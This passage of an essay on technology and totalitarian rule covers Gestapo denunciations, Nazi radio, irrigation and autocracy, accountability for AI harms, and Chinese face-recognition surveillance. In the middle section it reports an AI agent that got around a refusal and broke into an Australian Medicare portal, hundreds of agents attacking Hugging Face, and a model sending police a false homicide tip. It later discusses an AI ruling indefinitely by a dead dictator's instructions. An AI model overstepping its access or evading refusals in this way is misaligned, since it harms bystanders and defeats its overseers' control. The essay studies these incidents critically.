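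Their best reply is that the word describes an aim, so a government that tries to control everything and fails is still different from one that never tries. The political scientist Juan Linz made this distinction with Franco's regime in mind. Franco put up with the Church, the army and business as semi-independent powers, and had no very definite ideology. He was mostly content if Spaniards kept out of politics, whereas Stalin wanted Soviet citizens to attend meetings and applaud.

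Defining totalitarian rule by its aim seems better, since historians have shown that no government ever achieved complete control. Under that definition, technology can affect how close rulers get to complete control, but not whether their regime counts as totalitarian.

### How many secret policemen?

The historian Robert Gellately (2015), reviewing Frank McDonough's *The Gestapo*, writes that research on surviving case files has persuaded nearly all historians to abandon the view that the Nazi secret police were everywhere. People who had lived under the Nazis said they were for decades after the war, and Gellately often heard this when he began working on the Gestapo's records. Hitler's officials burned much of the evidence at the end of the war and bombing destroyed more, but about 70,000 case files survived in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer.

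The Gestapo had too few officers for the population it policed. *Denunciations aid understaffed police* (Far Outliers, 2009), a book extract, reports that 22 officials in Würzburg covered all of Lower Franconia, which had more than 840,000 people in 1939, or one official for every 38,000 inhabitants. Krefeld, a town of around 170,000, had between 12 and 14. At its largest, in 1944, the whole organisation had only about 32,000 staff, including clerks and typists.

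The Gestapo often learned about people's private lives from denunciations by the public. In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), Gellately examined Würzburg's files on Jews and on people who had dealings with them. Of 84 cases of "racial defilement", the Nazi term for sexual relations between Jews and people the regime classed as Aryan, 45 (54%) began with a denunciation by a member of the public. When he added people accused of being friendly to Jews, the share was 57% of 175 cases. His later work on Polish forced labourers produced a similar result. According to a University of Oregon course page summarising his samples from three regions, denunciations were almost everywhere the largest single source of information about friendships between Germans and Poles. The Gestapo had apparently observed none of these friendships directly.

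These percentages do not apply to everything the Gestapo did, because affairs happen in private and the police could hardly learn of one except from somebody close to the couple. Gellately also used a broader sample of 825 Düsseldorf files that the sociologist Reinhard Mann had drawn.

- Reports from the public began 213 cases (26%).
- Other police and control bodies supplied 139 (17%).
- The Gestapo's own officers and agents found 127 (15%).
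- Statements made under interrogation led to 110 (13%).

Most of the rest came from local authorities, the party and employers. For 103 cases, the file did not show a source. The public was still the largest single source, but it started only about a quarter of the cases.

Other historians think the new picture has gone too far. Eric Johnson, who studied Krefeld and Cologne, argued in *Nazi Terror* (1999) that the Gestapo pursued Jews and communists vigorously on its own initiative and treated most other Germans leniently. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, objects to the phrase "self-policing society" because it leaves out the regime. Gossip about a neighbour's girlfriend leads to her arrest only if a government has made the relationship a crime and sends someone to arrest her. Both points are fair. Gellately's figures show where information came from but cannot show how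 many Germans approved of Hitler. Gellately himself argues, in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*, that historians need to rethink what "consent" means under a dictatorship.

Police in free countries rely on tip-offs too. According to Gellately (2001), in *Denunciation as a Subject of Historical Research*, information from the public has been essential to European policing since modern police forces began. He and Fitzpatrick edited a book on the subject and used "accusatory practices" in its title because, according to *Comparative Horrors* in the London Review of Books, they thought "denunciation" sounded like something that happened under Hitler or Stalin but never in an English village. A dictatorship needs more tip-offs because it forbids more.

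### What rulers lost by needing help

People who inform on their neighbours have their own purposes. In one of the Würzburg cases, the police arrested a Jewish man and an Aryan woman after her estranged husband informed on them. The husband got rid of a rival and the Gestapo made an arrest, but in other cases the Gestapo wasted time on feuds between tenants or quarrels over a debt. Hitler complained that Germany was becoming a country of snoopers, which conflicted with his hope for a harmonious racial community. But his officials, Gellately explains, decided that too many tips were better than too few.

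Relying on informers also meant that rulers learned little where nobody wanted to inform. A joke among friends stayed secret if they all kept quiet, and a village that liked its priest could protect him. A more serious problem for rulers was that people could withdraw their help from a policy altogether. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, preached against the killing of disabled people, and copies of his sermon spread across the country. Later that month Hitler halted the central gassing programme, which had already killed more than 70,000 people. He did not arrest Galen, partly because he feared the effect on Catholics, whose support he needed for the war.

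The killing of disabled people continued more quietly, by starvation and injection, so the concession was smaller than it looked. No comparable protest stopped the deportation of the Jews. A ruler who depends on cooperation has to worry about harming groups whose neighbours will stand up for them, but his dependence gives victims very little protection if their neighbours are indifferent or hostile.

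East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had better equipment than the Gestapo. It tapped telephones, hid microphones and had machines for steaming open letters. It also employed about 91,000 people by 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, a far higher proportion than the Gestapo ever had. *Murder, Denunciation and Criminal Policing in Weimar Berlin*, an article mainly about an earlier period, mentions the shock when the archives revealed that hundreds of thousands of citizens had also worked as "informal collaborators". The machines had not reduced the need for people, because somebody still had to listen to the tapes and read the letters, work that AI might take over.

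All this information did not save the government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew about the demonstration beforehand and thousands of armed police were waiting, but the local commanders had no clear order from Berlin and did not want to start a massacre on their own authority. They let the crowd pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Radio before and after January 1933

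Radio is the technology people most often blame for Hitler. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examines how access to broadcasts affected votes for the Nazis. It compares places by their estimated signal strength rather than by how many people owned radios, because radio owners tended to be richer and to live in cities. Signal strength depended on where the transmitters stood and whether hills were in the way, which should have little to do with local politics.

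In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government controlled political broadcasting and largely kept the Nazis off the air. When it introduced pro-government news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio than elsewhere. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and by the election on 5 March access to radio helped the party instead.

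To illustrate the reversal, suppose one town gets a good radio signal and a similar town behind a hill gets none. If the Nazi vote rises by 10 points in the first town and 12 in the second while the government is broadcasting against the party, radio has lowered the Nazi vote by 2 points. If it rises by 12 in the first and 10 in the second after Hitler takes over, radio has raised it by 2. The transmitters, the hill and the receivers are the same in both elections, and only the people in charge of the broadcasts have changed.

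The change of sign is strong evidence that radio's political effect depended on who controlled it, which was a matter of law and institutions. If radio had naturally favoured dictators, it should have helped the Nazis in both periods. A lasting difference between places with good and bad reception is also unlikely to explain the change, because it would not switch direction in a few months.

Despite this result, a medium with few points of control, such as radio, greatly helps any government that holds them. A few transmitters served all of Germany, and Franz von Papen's government had brought broadcasting fully under state control in 1932. A new chancellor could therefore change what millions of people heard almost at once, and the politicians who had centralised radio did not get to choose who that chancellor would be. The Nazis took much longer to close, buy or intimidate Germany's several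 thousand newspapers.

Even then, radio had a limited effect. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, nearly 11 points more than in November but still not a majority, even though they also had the police and their own storm troopers to terrorise opponents. The study compares places with better and worse reception, so it cannot measure the effect of anything that reached everyone equally, such as speeches that people read in the papers.

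Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effects under the dictatorship. Broadcasts helped the party recruit members and later encouraged people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. These effects were strongest where antisemitism had a long history, and the propaganda backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. This fits well with Gellately's findings, because it suggests that radio increased the number of informers rather than replacing them, at least where people were already inclined to hate Jews.

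### Canals and total power

Karl Wittfogel made a much bolder claim about technology than any in the argument over radio. In *Oriental Despotism: A Comparative Study of Total Power* (1957), he argued that total power began with large-scale irrigation. Wittfogel was a German communist when the Nazis held him in concentration camps in 1933, but by the time he wrote the book he was a fierce anti-communist in America.

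Wittfogel argued that a farmer in a dry country can dig a ditch alone, but controlling a great river requires officials to assemble and feed thousands of labourers and decide who gets water and when. In his account, these officials can use the same organisation to collect taxes, build palaces and raise armies, and soon no other group is strong enough to resist them. He found this pattern in ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China, the same sort of river kingdoms in which Mumford placed the origin of authoritarian technics. ISET's *Link Between Irrigation and Autocracy* (2015) notes that Adam Smith and Karl Marx had already connected irrigation with autocracy. Wittfogel extended the argument to his own time by treating Soviet and Chinese communism as a new version of the old despotism.

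Wittfogel thought the rulers he described, despite their total power, mostly left village affairs, family life and minor religions alone, because supervising them would have cost more than it brought in. He called this a law of diminishing administrative returns, and he called the small freedoms that remained a "beggars' democracy". If totalitarianism is defined by a ruler's aims, most of his examples were no more than authoritarian, because their rulers did not try to control everything. They also had no mass party or ideology with which to do so.

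Specialists found many exceptions. The archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams argued that in Mesopotamia large state canals came after the first states, so the canals could hardly have created the states. Farmers also seem able to coordinate irrigation without a despot. In Bali, they shared water through local associations and temples. Around Valencia in Spain, they have for centuries elected judges from among themselves to settle disputes over irrigation.

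Exceptions cannot show whether Wittfogel was right on average. That requires comparing many countries, as Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender did in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017). Because powerful autocrats build canals, a simple comparison of canals with governments might mistake the effect for the cause. The researchers therefore measured how much irrigation *could* raise harvests in each place, given its geography and climate, which rulers do not control. They concluded that this rules out reverse causality, according to the abstract of an earlier draft reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *In defense of the Wittfogel thesis* (2012).

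Countries whose farming had depended on irrigation scored about six points lower on polity2, a democracy scale that runs from −10 to +10. That is the difference between a secure democracy at +8 and a country at +2 that mixes democratic and autocratic features. Bentzen and colleagues found a similar pattern among regions within countries. Wingender told ScienceNordic that farming history largely explains why North Africa is less democratic than Europe. Another researcher, Olsson, called the results compelling and surprising.

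The estimate is large, but it supports only part of Wittfogel's theory. He thought irrigation strengthened officials at the expense of private owners. *Irrigation and Autocracy* proposes nearly the opposite, that landed elites in dry areas monopolised the water and the land it could irrigate, which gave them the means and the motive to oppose democracy. The paper finds that landholding tends to be more unequal where societies depend more on irrigation, both in modern countries and in premodern societies described by ethnographers. This pattern is consistent with the paper's explanation but does not prove it.

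Even if reverse causality is ruled out, other explanations remain, because dry countries differ from wet ones in many ways besides farming. Several have a lot of oil, which can pay for an autocrat's police, and many were conquered by the same empires. Statistical controls can allow for some of this, and comparing regions within countries helps, but a dry climate always has effects other than irrigation. The polity2 score also measures only how leaders gain office, what checks they face and how far people can take part in politics. It leaves out ideology and control of private life, so an old-fashioned monarchy can score as low as a totalitarian state.

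Canals are nonetheless the best evidence so far that a technology can shape politics for centuries, and they can do so without injuring outsiders. A landlord who controls the only water for miles has power over his tenants because they depend on him and have nowhere else to go. He does not need to threaten them with harm, because a tenant who quarrels with him gets no water and so has no crop.

### Cause, means or condition?

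Countries did not tend to become totalitarian because they adopted technology. In the 1930s Americans had far more radios and telephones per person than Russians did, and they continued to elect Congress. The Soviet authorities used simpler equipment. Many of their listeners had a cheap loudspeaker, wired to a local relay station, that could play only what the station sent. The Great Terror of 1937 required even less technology. Moscow sent each region quotas of people to shoot and to send to the camps. Local officials filled the quotas using typed lists and pistols, and often asked for higher ones.

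Friedrich and Brzezinski's weaker claim, that totalitarian rule is impossible without modern technology, also fits poorly with the Khmer Rouge. Between 1975 and 1979 the regime emptied Cambodia's cities, abolished money, closed the schools, banned religion and made people eat in communal kitchens. Between a fifth and a quarter of the population died. Few regimes have come closer to controlling all of life, and the Khmer Rouge did it in a poor farming country with little more than guns, hunger and village informers. Friedrich and Brzezinski could answer that the guns were modern and that the regime lasted less than four years. Both are true, but the regime fell because Vietnam invaded, not because it lacked technology for communication or record-keeping.

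Technology therefore played a more modest role. It made particular acts of control faster or more thorough, and in some cases this mattered terribly. The Netherlands had an excellent population register that recorded people's religion, and a Dutch official, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card for the German occupiers that was very hard to forge. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians also blame the flat countryside, the strength of the SS in the occupation and the help that Dutch police gave, so nobody can say how many of the deaths were due to the register. But resistance fighters thought it important enough to attack, and in March 1943 a group dressed as policemen set fire to the Amsterdam registry. Only part of the records burned, but sympathetic firemen came slowly and then soaked as many of the rest as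 they could.

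## Who answers for AI harms to people who did not choose AI?

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, covers people who have never used ChatGPT. In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with routine requests for statistics and, when it was refused, found a way around the refusal. It reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records.

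OpenAI said it had not intended this, and ministers called the impact minor. The case is useful mainly because the delays are well documented. In November, a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
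| 19 June | Apparently nobody (the agent breaks in) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | Nobody new (OpenAI's email sits unread at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare) |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |
| 24 September | The public |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It had known about the problem for at least 29 of those days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, adds that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. The government was also slow, and some of its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before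 ministers were ready.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of a more serious one. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. METR, a research group that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI responded to the attack by searching the records of billions of past runs, where it found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had been less alert, Australians might have learned of the breach much later.

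Hugging Face had adopted AI as its business, but it had not agreed to be a target. It had engineers to investigate and could hire lawyers to seek damages. A Medicare patient had no way to discover the breach and no loss to sue over.

### Harms that involve no hacking

The break-ins are digital versions of physical spillover, the first of the four kinds of harm to non-adopters. Competitive loss is easiest to see among freelance writers. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance website Upwork after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They compared people in trades such as copywriting with people whose work a chatbot could not easily do. The first group got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Some of them probably adopted ChatGPT themselves, but those who refused still had to compete with it.

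Nobody owed the copywriters anything, because the law generally allows one business to take another's customers. Book authors did better in 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. An author whose sales fell because of a chatbot trained on a legal copy could not have claimed on that basis, and the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use.

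In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a surveillance image of a shoplifter. He spent about 30 hours in custody. He sued the police who had used the software, under laws that protect everyone from wrongful arrest. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

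For catastrophic harm, we can document only people's exposure to the risk. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs in October 2026, after researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The researchers wanted the flaws fixed, but criminals with a similar tool could have kept them secret and exploited them. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it endangered anyone who relied on those websites, and none of them could have named a person who had imposed the risk.

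The authors and Williams got money because they held a right that predated the technology. Neither the copywriters nor the people who relied on the websites had such a right.

### Apologies and subpoenas

Australia's parliament set up a committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). By then OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, but the government did not. Lexie White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in early October, and that he apologised. Kwon said the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he also said this monitoring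 had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

An Anthropic executive told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Parliament had no obvious way to check this. Both companies also acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell victims, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

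On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. It promised a regulator that could test models independently and impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules or were slow to report an incident. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, and the prime minister suggested that national security was the reason.

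The recommendations are also worded more softly than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official text, shows that one recommendation is only for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Another is for it to consider a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. In September a minister hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but by November the government planned to do so in 2027.

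OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia. The federal police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a crime. There may not have been a crime, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Australian press. Hacking laws generally punish a person who intends to gain access without permission. OpenAI says it had no such intent, and its agent is not a person. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue in future that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

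The AI researcher Toby Walsh said that fines would not deter such rich companies and that their executives should face criminal liability. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, complained that the government only ever considered the toughest measures. HeadTopics reports that companies which own up quickly can expect some protection from penalties. This should help victims find out what happened to them, but some of the companies that harmed them may go unpenalised.

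In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation it had begun in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the investigation as an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody.

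Consumer law is an odd fit for people who are not consumers. The FTC can act against an "unfair" practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and a bystander's injury might qualify. But bystanders cannot sue under this law themselves, so they have to wait for the agency to act. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that eight states had sued OpenAI a day earlier under their own consumer laws, over the safety and mental health of young people who use ChatGPT. It also reports that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia. Anyone police suspected because of such a tip would be neither a user nor a customer.

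### What the rules offer an outsider

The European Union has the strongest powers over the companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with the most powerful models must report serious incidents. It is less clear how these rules would apply to an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

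The Act gives outsiders much less. Anyone may complain to a national authority about an AI system, but the specific right to complain about a general-purpose model belongs to companies that build products with it. Neither kind of complaint leads to compensation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more for bystanders. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data even if somebody else bought the product. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia. It would not have helped the copywriters either, because it does not cover lost business without one of those other harms.

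Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. An auditor may find a fault before it hurts anyone, which a lawsuit cannot do. In July, an auditor would have been well placed to ask OpenAI who was monitoring its agents. But an audit alone gives no standing to people who did not choose AI. Unless they can also read the results or sue over them, they must rely on the auditor and the state to act for them.

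The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, and an injured outsider cannot invoke it. It may still have some indirect legal effect, because the FTC can bring a deception case against an American company that advertises a promise and breaks it, and the October subpoenas asked for marketing materials as well as safety records. But the FTC would decide whether to bring the case, and Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which in Engadget's view seems more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

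### Rich companies and short leads

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick cites an estimate that capital spending on AI will reach $700 billion in 2026. Few newcomers can compete on that scale, much as few small growers could afford a tomato harvester.

A company can spend enormous sums and still have to answer to people. In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Several went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, and others got to use the cable cheaply. AI companies may be spending so much because each fears the others. If so, they are not secure monopolists. Whether the spending leads to unaccountable power depends on what it buys. Customers can still leave a company that buys data centres, and courts can still fine it. But a company becomes harder to correct if it buys influence over the people who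 write the rules, as the lead industry did.

Closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them, usually lead open ones, which anybody can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind on average. The gap changes with every release, but if it stays near that size, it is hard to call the leading company a monopolist, because customers who dislike its prices or politics can switch to an open model that is almost as good.

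The supply of AI chips, however, is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Open models depend on these suppliers too. This gives the suppliers a lot of power, but it also means governments have only a few places to inspect or restrict, which also made CFCs easier to control.

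When the leading AI company is only slightly ahead of its competitors, customers benefit much more than bystanders because they can switch companies. Services Australia could not have avoided the break-in by switching to another AI company. If there are a dozen capable models instead of one, bystanders face a dozen possible sources of danger, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Competition can therefore reduce a company's power over its users without reducing its power to endanger everyone else.

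### Lazar's tests

In 2020 Apple and Google decided how smartphones could help trace people who had been near somebody with Covid. Their system protected privacy by keeping no central list of contacts, so human contact tracers could not use it in their work. Health authorities that wanted a different balance between privacy and contact tracing could not get it, because a tracing app would hardly work on most phones without the two companies' help.

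The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, uses this case to show why good results are not enough to justify power. For Lazar, one agent has power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options or beliefs. He measures power by its degree (how large the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same holder). Computers tend to increase all three. In the past, people could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of a company that sells software for predicting reoffending can do so by changing how the software defines fairness.

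Lazar asks three questions about any such power:

- *What* is it for? The holder should use it for justified ends.
- *How* does the holder use it? Those affected should get consistent treatment, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision, and someone should be able to dismiss a holder who persistently misuses it.
- *Who* holds it? The holder should have proper authority, which in an important institution should come from the people it serves.

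Lazar thinks good ends may outweigh the objections to power but cannot fully answer them without proper procedure and authority. This helps with a difficulty in Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of risk, which is inconsistent about whether benefits can excuse domination. On Lazar's view, people may have to put up with some beneficial power and still have a legitimate complaint about who holds it.

OpenAI's research into spending on medicines easily passes the first test because the subject is harmless and possibly useful. It fails the second because the agency was not warned and waited nearly three months for an explanation. It also fails the third because no Australian institution had authorised the company to run an experimental agent on government websites.

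Lazar also argues that an AI system may itself hold power if it can affect people substantially, could have acted otherwise and is not under anybody's effective control. This probably doesn't allow OpenAI to say that the agent, and not the company, had the power, because OpenAI could probably have controlled the agent but didn't. The company began real-time monitoring in October, soon after the incident, and it could probably have done something similar in June.

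The "who" test is less decisive than it looks. Many people were glad that Apple and Google refused to help governments build central lists of everybody's contacts. An elected health minister has more legitimate authority than a phone company but could misuse such a list, and a company's refusal is sometimes a useful check. Lazar is surely right that nobody elected Apple, but that does not show that governments would have made the better decision.

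### Butterick's company town

Butterick thinks AI could erode democracy even if it never malfunctions and nobody misuses it. He sees the replacement of workers as AI companies' main product. He accepts for the sake of argument that the companies will also make people better off by providing "goodies", which might one day include food and health care.

Governments could tax the AI companies and distribute the money, or AI could make most things very cheap, but Butterick expects the companies to provide benefits directly, as some American employers housed and fed their workers in the company towns of the late nineteenth century. An American who insults the government still gets her unemployment benefit because the constitution protects her speech, but a private company could cut her off. People who depended on such a company would probably side with it against a government that tried to regulate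 it. Earlier generations of workers won reforms because employers needed their labour and politicians needed their votes. Butterick thinks AI would take away workers' leverage over employers and weaken their leverage over politicians.

He compares the result to countries that depend on oil revenue. Their rulers can hand out money without taxing anybody, so they have less need to listen to their citizens. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but few political rights. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades before Hugo Chávez used oil money to win support and tighten his hold on the state.

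This is Mumford's "magnificent bribe" with a more detailed mechanism. It also resembles the power of a landlord who controls the only water for miles, and Butterick mentions farmers in the American West who came to depend on subsidised federal water. If he is right, AI companies could become very powerful without injuring anyone in the ordinary sense.

But his argument is a prediction, and several steps are doubtful. It depends on AI replacing workers on a huge scale, but Butterick, who represents people suing AI companies, also says that AI has so far delivered "middling results". He dismisses taxation because he thinks the companies would never consent to it, but governments do not normally need a taxpayer's consent. His point about revenue is stronger. By his figures, income and payroll taxes provided 84% of the American government's revenue in 2023, so mass unemployment would leave it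 short of money just when more people needed help. That shortage would weaken the government, but would also give it a strong reason to tax the companies that still had money.

Norway also weakens Butterick's argument more than he admits. It was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, it put much of the money into a public fund, and it is still a democracy. Butterick points to high dropout rates and loose public spending, but those are very different from losing the vote. Oil money seems most dangerous where the institutions that should control it are weak, and the same may be true of AI. Butterick himself says AI companies still need the public more than the public needs them.

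### Can people refuse?

Volunteers in a medical study can normally leave at any time, but the ethicist Odia Kane concludes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Data & Society, 2026) that individuals can seldom opt out of AI in a similar way. Someone who turns off location tracking on social media may still need it to order a taxi. If they give up their smartphone, they may lose touch with the people around them.

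Kane writes mostly about personal data, and refusal works even less well against the harms described here. A woman who had never used a chatbot was no safer from the Medicare agent than anyone else. A copywriter who refuses to use AI may lose more work than one who uses it. Robert Williams had not signed up for face recognition, but the police found his face in a database of driving licences. Refusing can also weaken a person's legal position, because someone who never becomes a customer has no contract to enforce and less protection under consumer law.

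Refusal does protect people from some things, such as what a company might do with their private conversations. It also becomes more effective when people refuse together. Kane mentions drivers for taxi apps in California who have organised against self-driving cars. Avoiding the cars as individuals would be useless if passengers preferred them, so the drivers are asking the state for more regulation, which would limit what other people may do. For that they need the kind of organisation that Olson thought large groups find hard to build.

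### Faster than before?

Defenders of the present system can reply that AI has attracted scrutiny far sooner than earlier technologies did. The dates partly support them. The EU's AI law came into force in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the first warning. Australia's government accepted the 18 recommendations within five months of the Medicare break-in.

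The public knew nothing for about fourteen weeks of that time, and the government made its decision less than seven weeks after the announcement. The politicians acted quickly once they knew, so the main delay was in finding out. OpenAI's 48-hour notice to New South Wales suggests that this delay can be shortened, though the company gave that notice voluntarily.

Scrutiny is also easier to get than control. Leaded petrol received plenty of attention in 1924 but stayed on sale for decades. Australia had no new AI law by the end of November 2026, and the FTC's subpoenas were only requests for evidence. A faster response also may not keep up with a faster technology. Five months is a long time if Burke is even roughly right that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

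The speed also depended on who the victim was. Australia's government acted within weeks when an agent entered one of its own websites. Williams waited more than four years for his settlement with Detroit, and by then a civil liberties organisation was representing him. The copywriters on Upwork began to lose work within months of ChatGPT's release and had nobody to claim compensation from.

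## Could AI make totalitarian rule easier to establish and harder to end?

The instrument claim holds that people could establish or keep totalitarian rule by using an AI that does exactly what they tell it. Such an AI would differ from OpenAI's agent, which broke into the Medicare portal although the company says nobody intended it to. Whether they could succeed depends mainly on which obstacles stopped or weakened earlier rulers and how far AI can remove them.

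### What dictators needed other people for

Dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 communist hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters would not have needed the unit's agreement if they had had weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves. They would still have needed people to build, fuel and repair the weapons, and others to run the railways and collect taxes, unless machines did that work too.

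Dictators have also been badly informed, because officials lie to them and subjects hide what they think. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported enormous harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu held a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had support. The crowd booed him, and a firing squad shot him four days later. AI can already search far more messages and camera footage than the Stasi's staff could, but it may not solve the whole problem. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that frightened people don't write what they think, so an AI trained on their posts learns little about dissent. Using Chinese censorship data, he found that an AI censor became less accurate as earlier repression increased, and lost the most accuracy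 in a crisis, when people suddenly spoke their minds.

Finally, dictators die, and Stalin's and Mao's successors ended the worst of the terror within a few years. Some rulers have tried to put off death. According to 80,000 Hours, Kazakhstan's leader spent millions in public money developing a probiotic yoghurt drink for this purpose. He resigned in 2019, and his chosen successor later pushed him out of his remaining post. A future dictator might leave an AI in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue his goals for ever. Computers can check copies of a file against one another and repair any that have changed, and 80,000 Hours suggests similar methods could stop the AI's goals from drifting.

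| What limited past rulers | What AI can do now | What nobody has built |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials could refuse | Recognise faces, steer some drones, do some office work | An army and a civil service that run without people |
| Rulers did not know what people thought | Search messages, posts and camera footage in bulk | A reliable way to learn the opinions of people who are hiding them |
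| Rulers died, and their successors changed course | Very little | An AI that could govern for generations by a dead man's instructions |

The strongest evidence about present systems therefore concerns surveillance.

### Face recognition and protest in China

*The Road to Digital Unfreedom* uses China's digital surveillance to illustrate the dangers it describes, but this can't show whether the surveillance works. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, and matched them with nearly three million government contracts. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with makers of face recognition, including one in Heilongjiang province for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

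They first tested whether unrest led to purchases. They compared each prefecture (usually a city and the surrounding countryside) with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all of China in the same quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. By their summary figures, that is roughly 18 more incidents followed by fewer than one extra contract, so the response was real but fairly modest.

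Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that they could attribute to the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home for reasons unrelated to the police budget. They used an algorithm to select, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, those that best predicted unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest attributed to the weather still led to purchases, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This method assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. Storms can also damage the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

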